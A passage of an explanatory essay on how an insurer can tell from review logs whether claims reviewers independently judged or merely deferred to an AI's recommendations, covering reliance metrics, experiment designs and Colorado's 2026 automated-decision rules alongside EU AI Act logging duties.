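People report checking sources more often than the click studies recorded. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) analysed interviews and comments in which 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. These were different people from those in the click studies, and they may verify an answer without opening its sources, for example by searching elsewhere. Still, the insurer should not accept a ticked box that reads "I have reviewed the evidence" instead of a log of what the reviewer opened.

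### Evidence read before and after the recommendation

Reviewer 14 opened the application form after reading in the summary that the claimant was fit for desk work. She may have been testing that statement or looking for support for it. If the form listed the claimant's job as "office administrator", that would have seemed to confirm the summary, although a job title doesn't show how long somebody can sit.

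An experiment in which physicians worked on written cases, not with patients, illustrates the risk. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians' judgement that a citation supported the AI's answer predicted whether they deferred to that answer, even when it was wrong and no source could really have supported it. According to the paper, new experiments would have to vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately to establish the effect of each.

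The record should show when the recommendation and each document appeared, and how the reviewer reached each page. A reviewer who follows a link from the summary sees the passage the AI selected, while one who uses the file list chooses for herself. Search terms are also useful, since a reviewer who searches the medical report for "sit" is probably testing the recommendation, and one who searches for "fit for work" may be trying to confirm it.

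Opening a document before reading the AI's summary is better evidence that a reviewer formed an independent view. Reading the document afterwards can still help, because the summary may lead her to a contradiction she would have missed in a long file. An auditor should therefore not judge the review by the order alone.

### Making the answer easy to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments and looked at whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five results where the explanation made the answer checkable. It did not clearly do better in any of the other 24, although three were ambiguous. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable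 after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

One of the five involved mazes. The AI indicated whether a path led to the exit and highlighted the path it had found. Following the highlighted path is quicker than solving the maze, so people could catch the AI's mistakes without doing all its work. However, this check can only confirm that a path exists. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, another path may still lead to the exit. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect a highlighted path to one exit to be of little help, because the person needs to see the shortest path to each exit.

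The same distinction applies to insurance claims. A reviewer can easily check "The policy lapsed on 3 March" by following a link to the page that gives the date. "She is fit for desk work" is harder to check, because a link to the employer's statement proves only that the employer said so. To verify the conclusion, reviewer 14 would have to know that nothing else in the file contradicts it, which a citation cannot show.

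Later research partly supports Fok and Weld. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) turns their idea into a measure called error verifiability, which is how far a justification helps people tell whether a given answer is right. The insurer could measure this with test claims by adding page links to half of the recommendations. The links are useful if they lead reviewers to reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

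Others doubt that making an answer checkable is enough. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a theory that people weigh the effort of verifying an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. Links to evidence reduce the effort, but a reviewer with forty claims waiting and little chance of hearing about her mistakes may still not use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked an AI's claims about scientific papers to the evidence for them, and did not find that people relied on the AI any less. The participants had only 20 to 30 minutes to work with unfamiliar papers. Some may also have left the AI's text unchanged because they trusted the interface to warn them of problems instead of checking the evidence themselves.

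Another difficulty, suggested by the experiment with physicians, is that a citation can persuade people without supporting the answer. The insurer should therefore log whether each statement had a link and whether the reviewer followed it. Staff should also check, on a sample of claims, whether the linked pages support the statements. To address omissions, the summary could end with a list of the documents it does not cite, each with a link and page count. For reviewer 14, that list would have included the medical report.

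## Telling independent judgement from deference in the log

The insurer's record of the 10:32 approval now shows two buttons, 41 seconds of active review time and one of six documents opened. These details make it more likely that reviewer 14 deferred to the AI, but they don't show what the reviewer would have decided without its recommendation.

When a reviewer decides a claim only once, with the AI's recommendation in front of her, no log can show what she would have decided without it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two or more explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

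Even knowing what the reviewer would have decided without the recommendation would not settle whether she deferred to it. If reviewer 14 would have refused the claim anyway, she may still have deferred by accepting the recommendation without thinking about it. If the recommendation changed her mind, it may have pointed her to a policy clause that she then read and found convincing, which is not deference.

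### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

The most direct remedy is to record the reviewer's own answer, or prior judgement, before the software reveals the recommendation. This supplies y_H, the term in Guo and colleagues' reliance formula that is missing from the log. Reviewer 14 would open the file, choose one of the four outcomes and give a short reason before seeing the AI's summary. If she had read the medical report and chosen "refuse", her later approval of the refusal would need little explanation. If she had chosen "ask for more evidence" and then approved the refusal 20 seconds after seeing the summary, an investigator would know to ask why she changed her answer.

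*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, and the software then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. The developers demonstrated it on a single research paper, so this order is feasible, but they did not test how it affects reviewers.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a screen so that people must think before they can accept advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredients to replace in meals. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people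 who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and list cognitive forcing among the few measures with a positive influence, whereas displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect.

The main drawback of asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation is the time it takes, since a first answer is only a guess unless the reviewer has read the file. The insurer could ask for these judgements on a random tenth of its claims, but reviewers would probably read those claims more closely than the rest. The insurer might then underestimate how much reviewers defer when they use the ordinary screen, because answering first may make them defer less.

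People also anchor on their own first answer and move too little towards advice, especially advice far from their own view. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Answering first may therefore protect claimants from the AI's mistakes but also make reviewers less likely to use the AI to correct their own. The analysis does not show how much of this reluctance to switch came from answering first. In an earlier experiment on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered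 first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues gives reasons to reconsider that result.

Reviewers whose first answer matches the AI's recommendation may also miss problems in its reasoning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less. If reviewer 14 had already leaned towards refusal, a recommendation to refuse could have stopped her looking for the finding that the summary left out.

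Berger and colleagues propose never showing the first reviewer the recommendation. A person and the AI decide separately, the organisation accepts their answer if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The log would contain an answer that the AI could not have influenced. In the researchers' calculations, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, the method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time, whereas 80% of people who were given AI advice kept their own correct answer. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An insurer that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful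 payment might reasonably decide against it.

### Measuring how far reviewers move

With a prior judgement in the record, the insurer can measure how much the recommendation changed the answer. For numerical judgements, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer first estimates that a claimant can do two hours of desk work a day, the AI says eight, and the reviewer settles on five. The weight is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. An average of 0.5 can mislead, because half the reviewers may have adopted the advice completely and half ignored it. The weight also doesn't measure whether a reviewer was right to change her estimate.

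Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates that take account of who was right:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI / cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / cases where the reviewer was first right and the AI wrong

Like Guo and colleagues' formula, both rates leave out cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose the insurer's reviewers were initially wrong and the AI was right in 20 claims, and the reviewers switched to the AI's answer in 15 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 75%. In another 10 claims, the reviewers were initially right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 4, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. They were right in 19 of the 30 claims overall, and would have been right in 20 if they had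 always followed the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who received advice without explanations scored 29.6% for relative AI reliance and 71.9% for relative self-reliance. They therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they followed correct advice. The researchers took the self-reliance score to mean that people could recognise wrong advice quite well, but participants seem to have disliked changing their answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

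A newer approach, which Berger and colleagues use, separates these two things with signal detection theory. It starts from the hit rate (HR), the share of correct advice that people follow when they disagree with it, and the false alarm rate (FAR), the corresponding share of wrong advice:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and 0 means none. The second, c, is the general tendency to reject advice, and is negative for people who accept it readily. Applying the formulas to the figures above gives:

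| Group | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's reviewers (invented) | 75% | 60% | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The invented reviewers are about as good at recognising wrong advice as the people in the ten datasets, even though they accept far more of it. Telling them to be more sceptical would change c, but not necessarily d′. (The figures for the ten datasets hide large differences between them.)

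Guo and colleagues make a similar separation by counting the right answers lost to each kind of failing. In the invented example, the reviewers followed the AI in 21 of the 30 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell who was right would follow it in 20 and get all 30 right. If she had to follow it in exactly 21, she would accept the 20 correct recommendations and one wrong one, and get 29 right. The reliance loss is therefore one right answer, lost by following the AI once too often. The reviewers got only 19 right, and the other 10 lost answers are the discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong claims in which to follow the AI.

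Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain over the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the human. Here that gain is 30 − 20 = 10, so the losses are 0.1 and 1.0. No real reviewer could be right every time, so they also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases. The insurer could replace the count of right answers with a score that penalises wrongful refusals more heavily.

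Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school entrance questions and found that people followed the AI too often, but that this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. An insurer with the same result would gain more from helping reviewers check particular claims than from setting a target for how often they reject the AI's recommendations.

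Researchers have not agreed on one measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten used an older one. The older approach also counts a wrong answer as overreliance when the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake independently. The same log can therefore produce quite different rates of overreliance, depending on the measure. If the insurer keeps the first answer, the recommendation, the final answer and any later finding about which was right, it can calculate all of these rates.

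### Withholding recommendations at random

Hiding the AI's recommendation on a random selection of claims also shows what reviewers decide without it. The AI still assesses these claims, and the log stores its hidden recommendations. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 1,000 medical claims and the software hides 200 of those recommendations. Reviewers refuse 90% of the claims where they see the recommendation and 60% of the claims where they don't. Showing the recommendation therefore adds about 30 refusals per 100 claims, with a plausible range of 23 to 37. At least a third of the refusals made with the recommendation would not have happened without it. The share could be higher, because some reviewers may have reacted against the recommendation and paid claims they would otherwise have refused.

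The comparison avoids anchoring because nobody has to give two answers, but it applies to the department as a whole and cannot show which refusals the AI caused. It also doesn't distinguish reviewers who deferred to the AI from those who were persuaded by good evidence. To tell the two apart, the insurer needs to know whether the extra refusals were right and whether reviewers opened the documents before refusing.

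Withholding the AI's recommendation at random raises an ethical problem, because chance decides which claimants may get a worse decision. If the AI improves decisions, claimants whose reviewers don't see the recommendation lose out, and if it makes decisions worse, the other claimants do. The insurer can reduce the harm by showing the reviewer the recommendation after she has decided but before the decision takes effect, so that she can still correct a mistake. The comparison would use her first decision. But reviewers may take less care over that decision if they know they will see the recommendation afterwards.

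*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) builds on a field experiment by Imai and colleagues in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial, seeing an algorithm's assessment in some cases but not in others. This design depends on the assumption that seeing the assessment in one case does not change how the judge decides the next. Imai and colleagues found no sign of such a carry-over, but acknowledged that their test might have missed one.

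Carry-over can bias the result considerably. Wang and Baiocchi model reviewers who gradually get used to accepting advice. In a simple version with invented numbers, the chance that a reviewer's decision matches the AI's recommendation is

P = 0.60 + 0.10 × Z + 0.20 × S × Z

where Z is 1 if the reviewer sees the recommendation and 0 if not, and S is the share of her earlier claims that came with a visible recommendation. A reviewer who sees the advice for the first time matches it 70% of the time, and one who has always seen it matches it 90% of the time. In ordinary use, then, the AI raises agreement by 30 points. If the insurer hides half of the recommendations, S is only about 0.5, and the trial shows an increase of 20 points. Hiding 5% would give about 29 points, but would leave fewer hidden claims to compare. In Wang and Baiocchi's survey of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, only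 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

Their solution is to randomise reviewers instead of claims. Some reviewers always see the recommendations, some never do, and others start or stop seeing them on staggered dates. Reviewers who have just started show the immediate effect of the advice. Comparing them with long-term users shows the effect of habit. Comparing reviewers who have just stopped with those who never had the AI shows whether using it has weakened their skills. The design needs more people, at least ten for a trial with five periods, and the AI must not change during the trial. A small department whose supplier updates the model every month would struggle to use it.

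The insurer can also compare three ways of deciding: reviewers alone, reviewers with the AI, and the AI alone. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out assumptions under which a trial can make this comparison even though the AI never decided a case by itself. One assumption is that the reviewer's decision is unrelated to how the case would have turned out, after accounting for the recorded facts, the AI's recommendation and whether she saw it. An unlogged phone call to the claimant's doctor would break that assumption.

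The AI itself is an easier source of chance variation, because it might write "clearly fails" for one claim and "leans towards refusal" for a very similar one. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) treats such chance differences as small experiments. For each output, the log must also record an alternative that the AI could have produced and the relative probability of the two. An insurer could then learn how blunt wording affects its reviewers' decisions without hiding anything from them, but it could not learn how they would decide without the AI.

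### Planting claims with known answers

Seeded cases test whether reviewers catch a wrong recommendation, which is the outcome that matters most. The insurer could plant a file containing a finding like the one in reviewer 14's case, with a summary that omits the finding and recommends refusal. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 such errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the department may miss most errors or fewer than a quarter of them. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. Twenty cases are also too few to rank individual reviewers, since one who catches 16 may just have been luckier than one who catches 12.

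The insurer also needs to plant correct recommendations. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so the catch rate means little without the share of correct recommendations she rejects. Together, the two rates give d′ and c, as before, and reviewers don't have to give a first answer.

Good test files take a lot of work, because somebody has to write six documents that are consistent except for the intended discrepancies. Reusing old claims under new names takes less work, but it exposes real people's medical details to more staff, and a reviewer may remember the case. Every test also delays a real claimant. The software must keep test decisions out of the systems that send letters and payments. It is fairer to tell reviewers that some claims are tests, without saying which ones.

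Reviewers who know about the tests may look harder for errors, which could bias the results. If 10% of claims contain a planted error and the AI is otherwise wrong in 2%, reviewers will also see errors far more often than in normal work. The insurer should therefore plant errors rarely and accept that a useful sample will take months to collect. Planted errors also test only for mistakes the insurer has thought of, so a department that catches every omitted medical finding could still miss dates that the AI has misread.

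Missing an error does not prove deference, because a careful reviewer can misread a report. Catching one is better evidence of independent judgement, unless something odd in the summary revealed it.

### Reading the four signals together

All three remedies produce rates for a department or, at best, a first answer for some claims. For an ordinary approval such as the one at 10:32, an investigator still has only the passive signals. Together they narrow the possibilities more than each does alone, but every pattern has a rival explanation:

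| Pattern in the record | More likely reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short review, key document unopened, approval | Deference | She read the file on an earlier visit or on paper, or the policy had plainly lapsed |
| Same, with forceful wording and one easy option | Deference that the screen encouraged | The wording was justified and the claim was simple |
| Key document read before the recommendation appeared, approval | Independent judgement | She skimmed the document without reaching a view |
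| Key document read afterwards, long review, approval | The evidence persuaded her | She looked only for support, or left the page open |
| Key document read, approval where rejection needs a page of text | Independent agreement | She disagreed but avoided the extra work |
| Short review, key document unopened, rejection | Habitual distrust of the AI | She recognised an error she had seen before |

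When a reviewer reads the key document and then approves, the recorded time and evidence both suggest a careful review. Only the effort recorded for each option can give a reason to doubt that.

An investigator can express the strength of a pattern with Bayes' rule, which combines the pattern with what was likely beforehand:

P(deference | pattern) = P(pattern | deference) × P(deference) / P(pattern)

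Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first pattern in the table occurs in 60% of deferential reviews and 10% of independent ones. If half of all approvals in the department are deferential, the pattern occurs in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of approvals. Deferential reviews account for 30 of those 35 points, so an approval that shows the pattern has an 86% probability of being deferential. If only 20% of approvals are deferential, the figures are 12 points out of 20, and the probability is 60%. Inferring deference from the pattern would then be wrong about 4 times in 10, which is far too often for a disciplinary case.

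Real values for the 60% and the 10% are hard to obtain, because nobody can sort past reviews into deferential and independent ones from the log. The insurer could watch a sample of reviews, ask the reviewers to explain their reasoning as they go, and compare the results with their prior judgements. People tend to be more careful when observed, so these values would still be rough. The calculation also treats every review as either deferential or independent, although a review in which the evidence persuaded the reviewer is neither.

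Signals in the log can overlap, and treating them as separate evidence then overstates the probability of deference. Suppose deferential reviews are four times as likely as independent ones to be short, and five times as likely to be completed without opening the report. Multiplying these ratios gives 20, which would raise the probability of deference from 50% to 95%. But a reviewer who doesn't open a long report will nearly always finish sooner, so the two signals largely overlap. If the combination is only six times as common among deferential reviews, the probability is 86%. The insurer should therefore measure how often combinations of signals occur, and should choose which combinations to measure before it looks at the reviewer it suspects.

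### What an override rate leaves out

Override rates are easier to collect than any of these measures, which is probably why organisations report them so often. The rate combines three quantities:

o = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here o is the override rate, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and f is the share of right ones that they reject. Very different departments can have the same rate:

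| AI wrong (e) | Wrong recommendations rejected (h) | Right recommendations rejected (f) | Override rate (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Reviewers in the first department catch every error. Those in the second miss nine errors out of ten, and those in the third do no better than if they rejected claims at random. Once the insurer knows the AI's error rate, e, it can use the override rate, o, to calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught, which is o / e. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers override it 3% of the time, they caught at most 15% of its mistakes.

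Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and they reportedly depart from its result in about 3% of cases. Until 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics have read both figures as signs of rubber-stamping. They may be right, but neither figure shows how often staff should have overruled the software.

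The error rate in these systems is hard to establish. A prisoner who stays in prison because of a high score has little opportunity to reoffend, so nobody finds out whether the score was wrong. No later event shows whether a job-seeker's profile was right, unless the job centre gives similar people different kinds of help and compares how they get on. Experienced staff could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the software's result, which would at least show how often the clerks' approvals differ from a fresh judgement.

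AI developers have begun to publish approval rates too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, in which the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The company regarded approval fatigue as a problem and built classifiers to make some of these decisions automatically. Unlike claims reviewers, these users set the task themselves, so they often know which commands to expect, and most commands are probably harmless. If 1% of the requests were dangerous, the 7% that users turned down could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

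## What the law asks the record to show

No log can prove how a reviewer reached a decision, so a law that depends on the answer has to assign the burden of proof. Colorado's new rules put it on the business. Once a reviewer has seen an AI's recommendation about a person, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. A business that claims otherwise has to show what the reviewer did.

The rules implement Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI law, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The Act covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It applies only when the output "materially influences"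 a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan, home or insurance.

An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a de minimis factor (one too small to matter). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a person check every output does not exempt a business. The business has to show how little the output counted in the decision.

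### Two proposed tests of influence

In August 2026, the state asked for comments on two ways to apply this definition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) calls them Standard 1 and Standard 2, but "independence standard" and "other-evidence standard" describe them better:

| | Independence standard (Standard 1) | Other-evidence standard (Standard 2) |
|---|---|---|
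| De minimis factor | One with only a trivial or incidental impact | One that is not a substantial factor |
| Questions about the review | Did the decision-maker see the output first? Does the decision match it? Did she see the primary evidence, or only the output? Was her judgement independent? | Did she analyse other information? Did it support the outcome and count for much more than the output? Did she have the knowledge and authority to decide on that basis? |
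| Evidence for the business | She recorded a judgement before the output was available, never saw the output or decided against it; or a documented cut-off, applied consistently, settled the case | She independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the necessary knowledge and authority |

Both standards contained the same presumption, which applied if three conditions were met. First, an output about the person had to constrain an "option set", set a threshold or produce something like a score or recommendation. Second, the decision-maker had to have seen the output, or the business had to have used it to screen what she saw. Third, the outcome had to be consistent with the output.

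Reviewer 14's insurer would struggle to meet either standard. The reviewer recorded no judgement before seeing the recommendation she approved, and she spent nine seconds on one page of the application form.

The standards differ more in how they treat two imaginary colleagues. The first reads the recommendation, then spends 40 minutes on all six documents and concludes that they support refusal. Under the other-evidence standard, the insurer has a good case. Under the independence standard, it would still need persuasive evidence that the recommendation had not shaped her reading. The second colleague glances at the application form, enters "refuse" and only then sees the recommendation. The independence standard lists such a recorded judgement as relevant evidence, however little she read. Under the other-evidence standard, the insurer would have almost nothing to rely on, because she reviewed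 no substantial information. A record of any judgement made before seeing the recommendation, and of the documents opened before that judgement, would cover both cases.

Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that businesses would find the other-evidence standard easier to satisfy, given how they use these tools today. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) says either standard could require businesses to preserve evidence of independent judgement.

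Both standards also left out tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If the insurer's agent had written its 180-word summary without recommending anything, the insurer could have argued that the Act did not apply. The summary's omission of the medical finding might still have led reviewer 14 to refuse. But the insurer's argument could fail, because the August text counted any "characterization" of the person as an inference, and "fit for desk work" looks like a characterization.

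### The rules adopted in November

An interim draft of 6 October followed the other-evidence standard more closely. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists the evidence a business could use, including independent analysis of substantial primary evidence and the authority to reach a different decision. Another factor in the draft was whether internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative. This is the closest the Colorado drafts came to addressing framing strength. If an insurer's training slides told reviewers to depart from the AI only in exceptional cases, the slides would be evidence against the insurer.

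Another factor in the draft was whether the system processes data the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate. Reviewer 14's file had six documents, so she could have checked everything the agent used. A lender's employee who sees a score computed from thousands of transactions can't do that, and a log of the documents the employee opened would show only part of what the score was based on.

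The state adopted its final text on 19 November 2026, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, the presumption covers outputs such as a score or recommendation about a person if the business reviewed them "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut it, a business can show that the decision-maker:

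- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct her own review
- had expertise in the subject.

A decision that was inconsistent with the output also counts as evidence.

Neither August standard mentioned time. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, concerns the time a reviewer had, not the time she used. If reviewer 14 had a free hour and spent 41 seconds on the claim, she had the time but did not do the review. If forty claims were waiting and she had to clear them by noon, the insurer would have trouble showing that she had the time. The record therefore needs to include the workload and any time target as well as active review time.

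It is less clear whether the output still has to agree with the outcome before the presumption applies. The October draft included that condition, but the passages Staney quotes do not, and neither do the three triggers in Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. According to that summary, the presumption applies if the decision-maker reviewed the output, if the business used it to filter or organise the information considered, or if it led to a decision without meaningful human involvement. These accounts suggest that the state dropped the condition, but neither reports the deletion. The list of rebuttal evidence does not settle the question either, because the independence standard treated an inconsistent decision as rebuttal evidence and still required agreement for the presumption.

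The difference would matter if, for example, the AI had recommended paying a claim and reviewer 14 had refused it. If the reviewer must still agree with the AI for a presumption to arise, none arises here. If agreement is not required, the insurer has to rebut the presumption by producing both the recommendation and the decision. In both cases, the insurer needs a log that links the recommendation to the decision.

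In one of the hiring examples in the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal.

Barnes & Thornburg describes a more difficult case, in which an AI ranks several hundred applicants and the manager interviews mainly those with the highest scores. Even if the interviews are thorough, the employer would have no independent review to show for most of the people rejected, because they were never interviewed.

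### What follows from the presumption

The presumption determines only whether the Act applies to a decision, not whether the decision was right, whether the review was careful or whether anyone discriminated. An insurer can rebut it and still have reviewed the claim badly, for instance if the reviewer studied five documents but missed the medical report. Failing to rebut it is not itself a violation, but the insurer must then give the claimant the notices and rights that come with a covered decision, including a disclosure about the AI's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome.

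A cautious insurer could therefore treat every refusal that involves the AI as covered and never try to rebut the presumption. An insurer that prefers to rebut it needs its evidence within those 30 days, because it must know by then whether to send the disclosure. Oddly, this means a claimant whose reviewer read the whole file may be entitled to less explanation than one whose reviewer read almost nothing.

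Business groups objected to the presumption throughout the rulemaking. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, argued that the agreement condition confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who reached the AI's conclusion independently, and Crenshaw argued that this would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have people review decisions. The Chamber wanted the state to base the test on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent analysis instead.

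Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the insurer holds the log, which the claimant has never seen. If the state did drop the agreement condition, it removed the words the Chamber disliked without adopting the narrower test, so the presumption now covers more decisions. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, had asked for stronger rules.

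The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties under them, but did not get this. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the adopted rules become final 20 days after publication. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and through 2030 he must generally give a business 60 days to correct an alleged violation before seeking penalties.

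The Colorado attorney general can't enforce the Act yet because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in federal court. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act, which would give it until 17 December 2026. The attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The firm notes that xAI might not file one. The court's order restricts enforcement but doesn't change the date the Act takes effect.

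### Reviews that the claimant requests

Colorado's most explicit list of log fields concerns a later stage. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required businesses to keep a record of each such review showing:

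- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the review timestamps
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the consumer supplied
- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output, with a written justification.

The published accounts don't show whether the adopted rules kept this list. Under the Act, the reviewer is expected to consider the relevant primary evidence, but even the full list only requires the record to show what was available to her. Reviewer 14 had working links to all six documents, so her record would have met that requirement even if she had opened none of them. Timestamps alone would not show that she had read anything.

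In a public comment from October, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill proposed addressing this gap by keeping records of what human reviewers actually considered. The insurer could do so by adding fields to the draft for the pages opened and the active time spent on each.

The August draft doesn't always require the reviewer to read the original documents. In one example, a store refuses a shopper a credit card. Once the reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, no further review is needed. A useful record of such a case would note the system check, and it would be misleading to criticize the reviewer for not opening the evidence.

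The draft also treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is reasonable for a single case, but upholding the decision is not a sign that the review lacked meaning.

The Act also gives deployers, its term for businesses that use these systems, a more general duty to keep records. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives the period as three years. An insurer should check that figure against the Act before setting a deletion date.

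### The European Union and the UK

The EU's AI Act mainly requires logs of what the system does. For AI that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 12 requires the developer to build in automatic recording of events. Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 requires details of the people involved only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify who verified the results. It does not generally require logs of how long reviewers took or what they read.

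Other articles deal with the quality of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A log of documents opened or the results of seeded cases would help show that this oversight works, but the Act does not require either.

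These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Even then, the duties might not apply to Reviewer 14's claim, because the Annex III entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies and doesn't mention claims.

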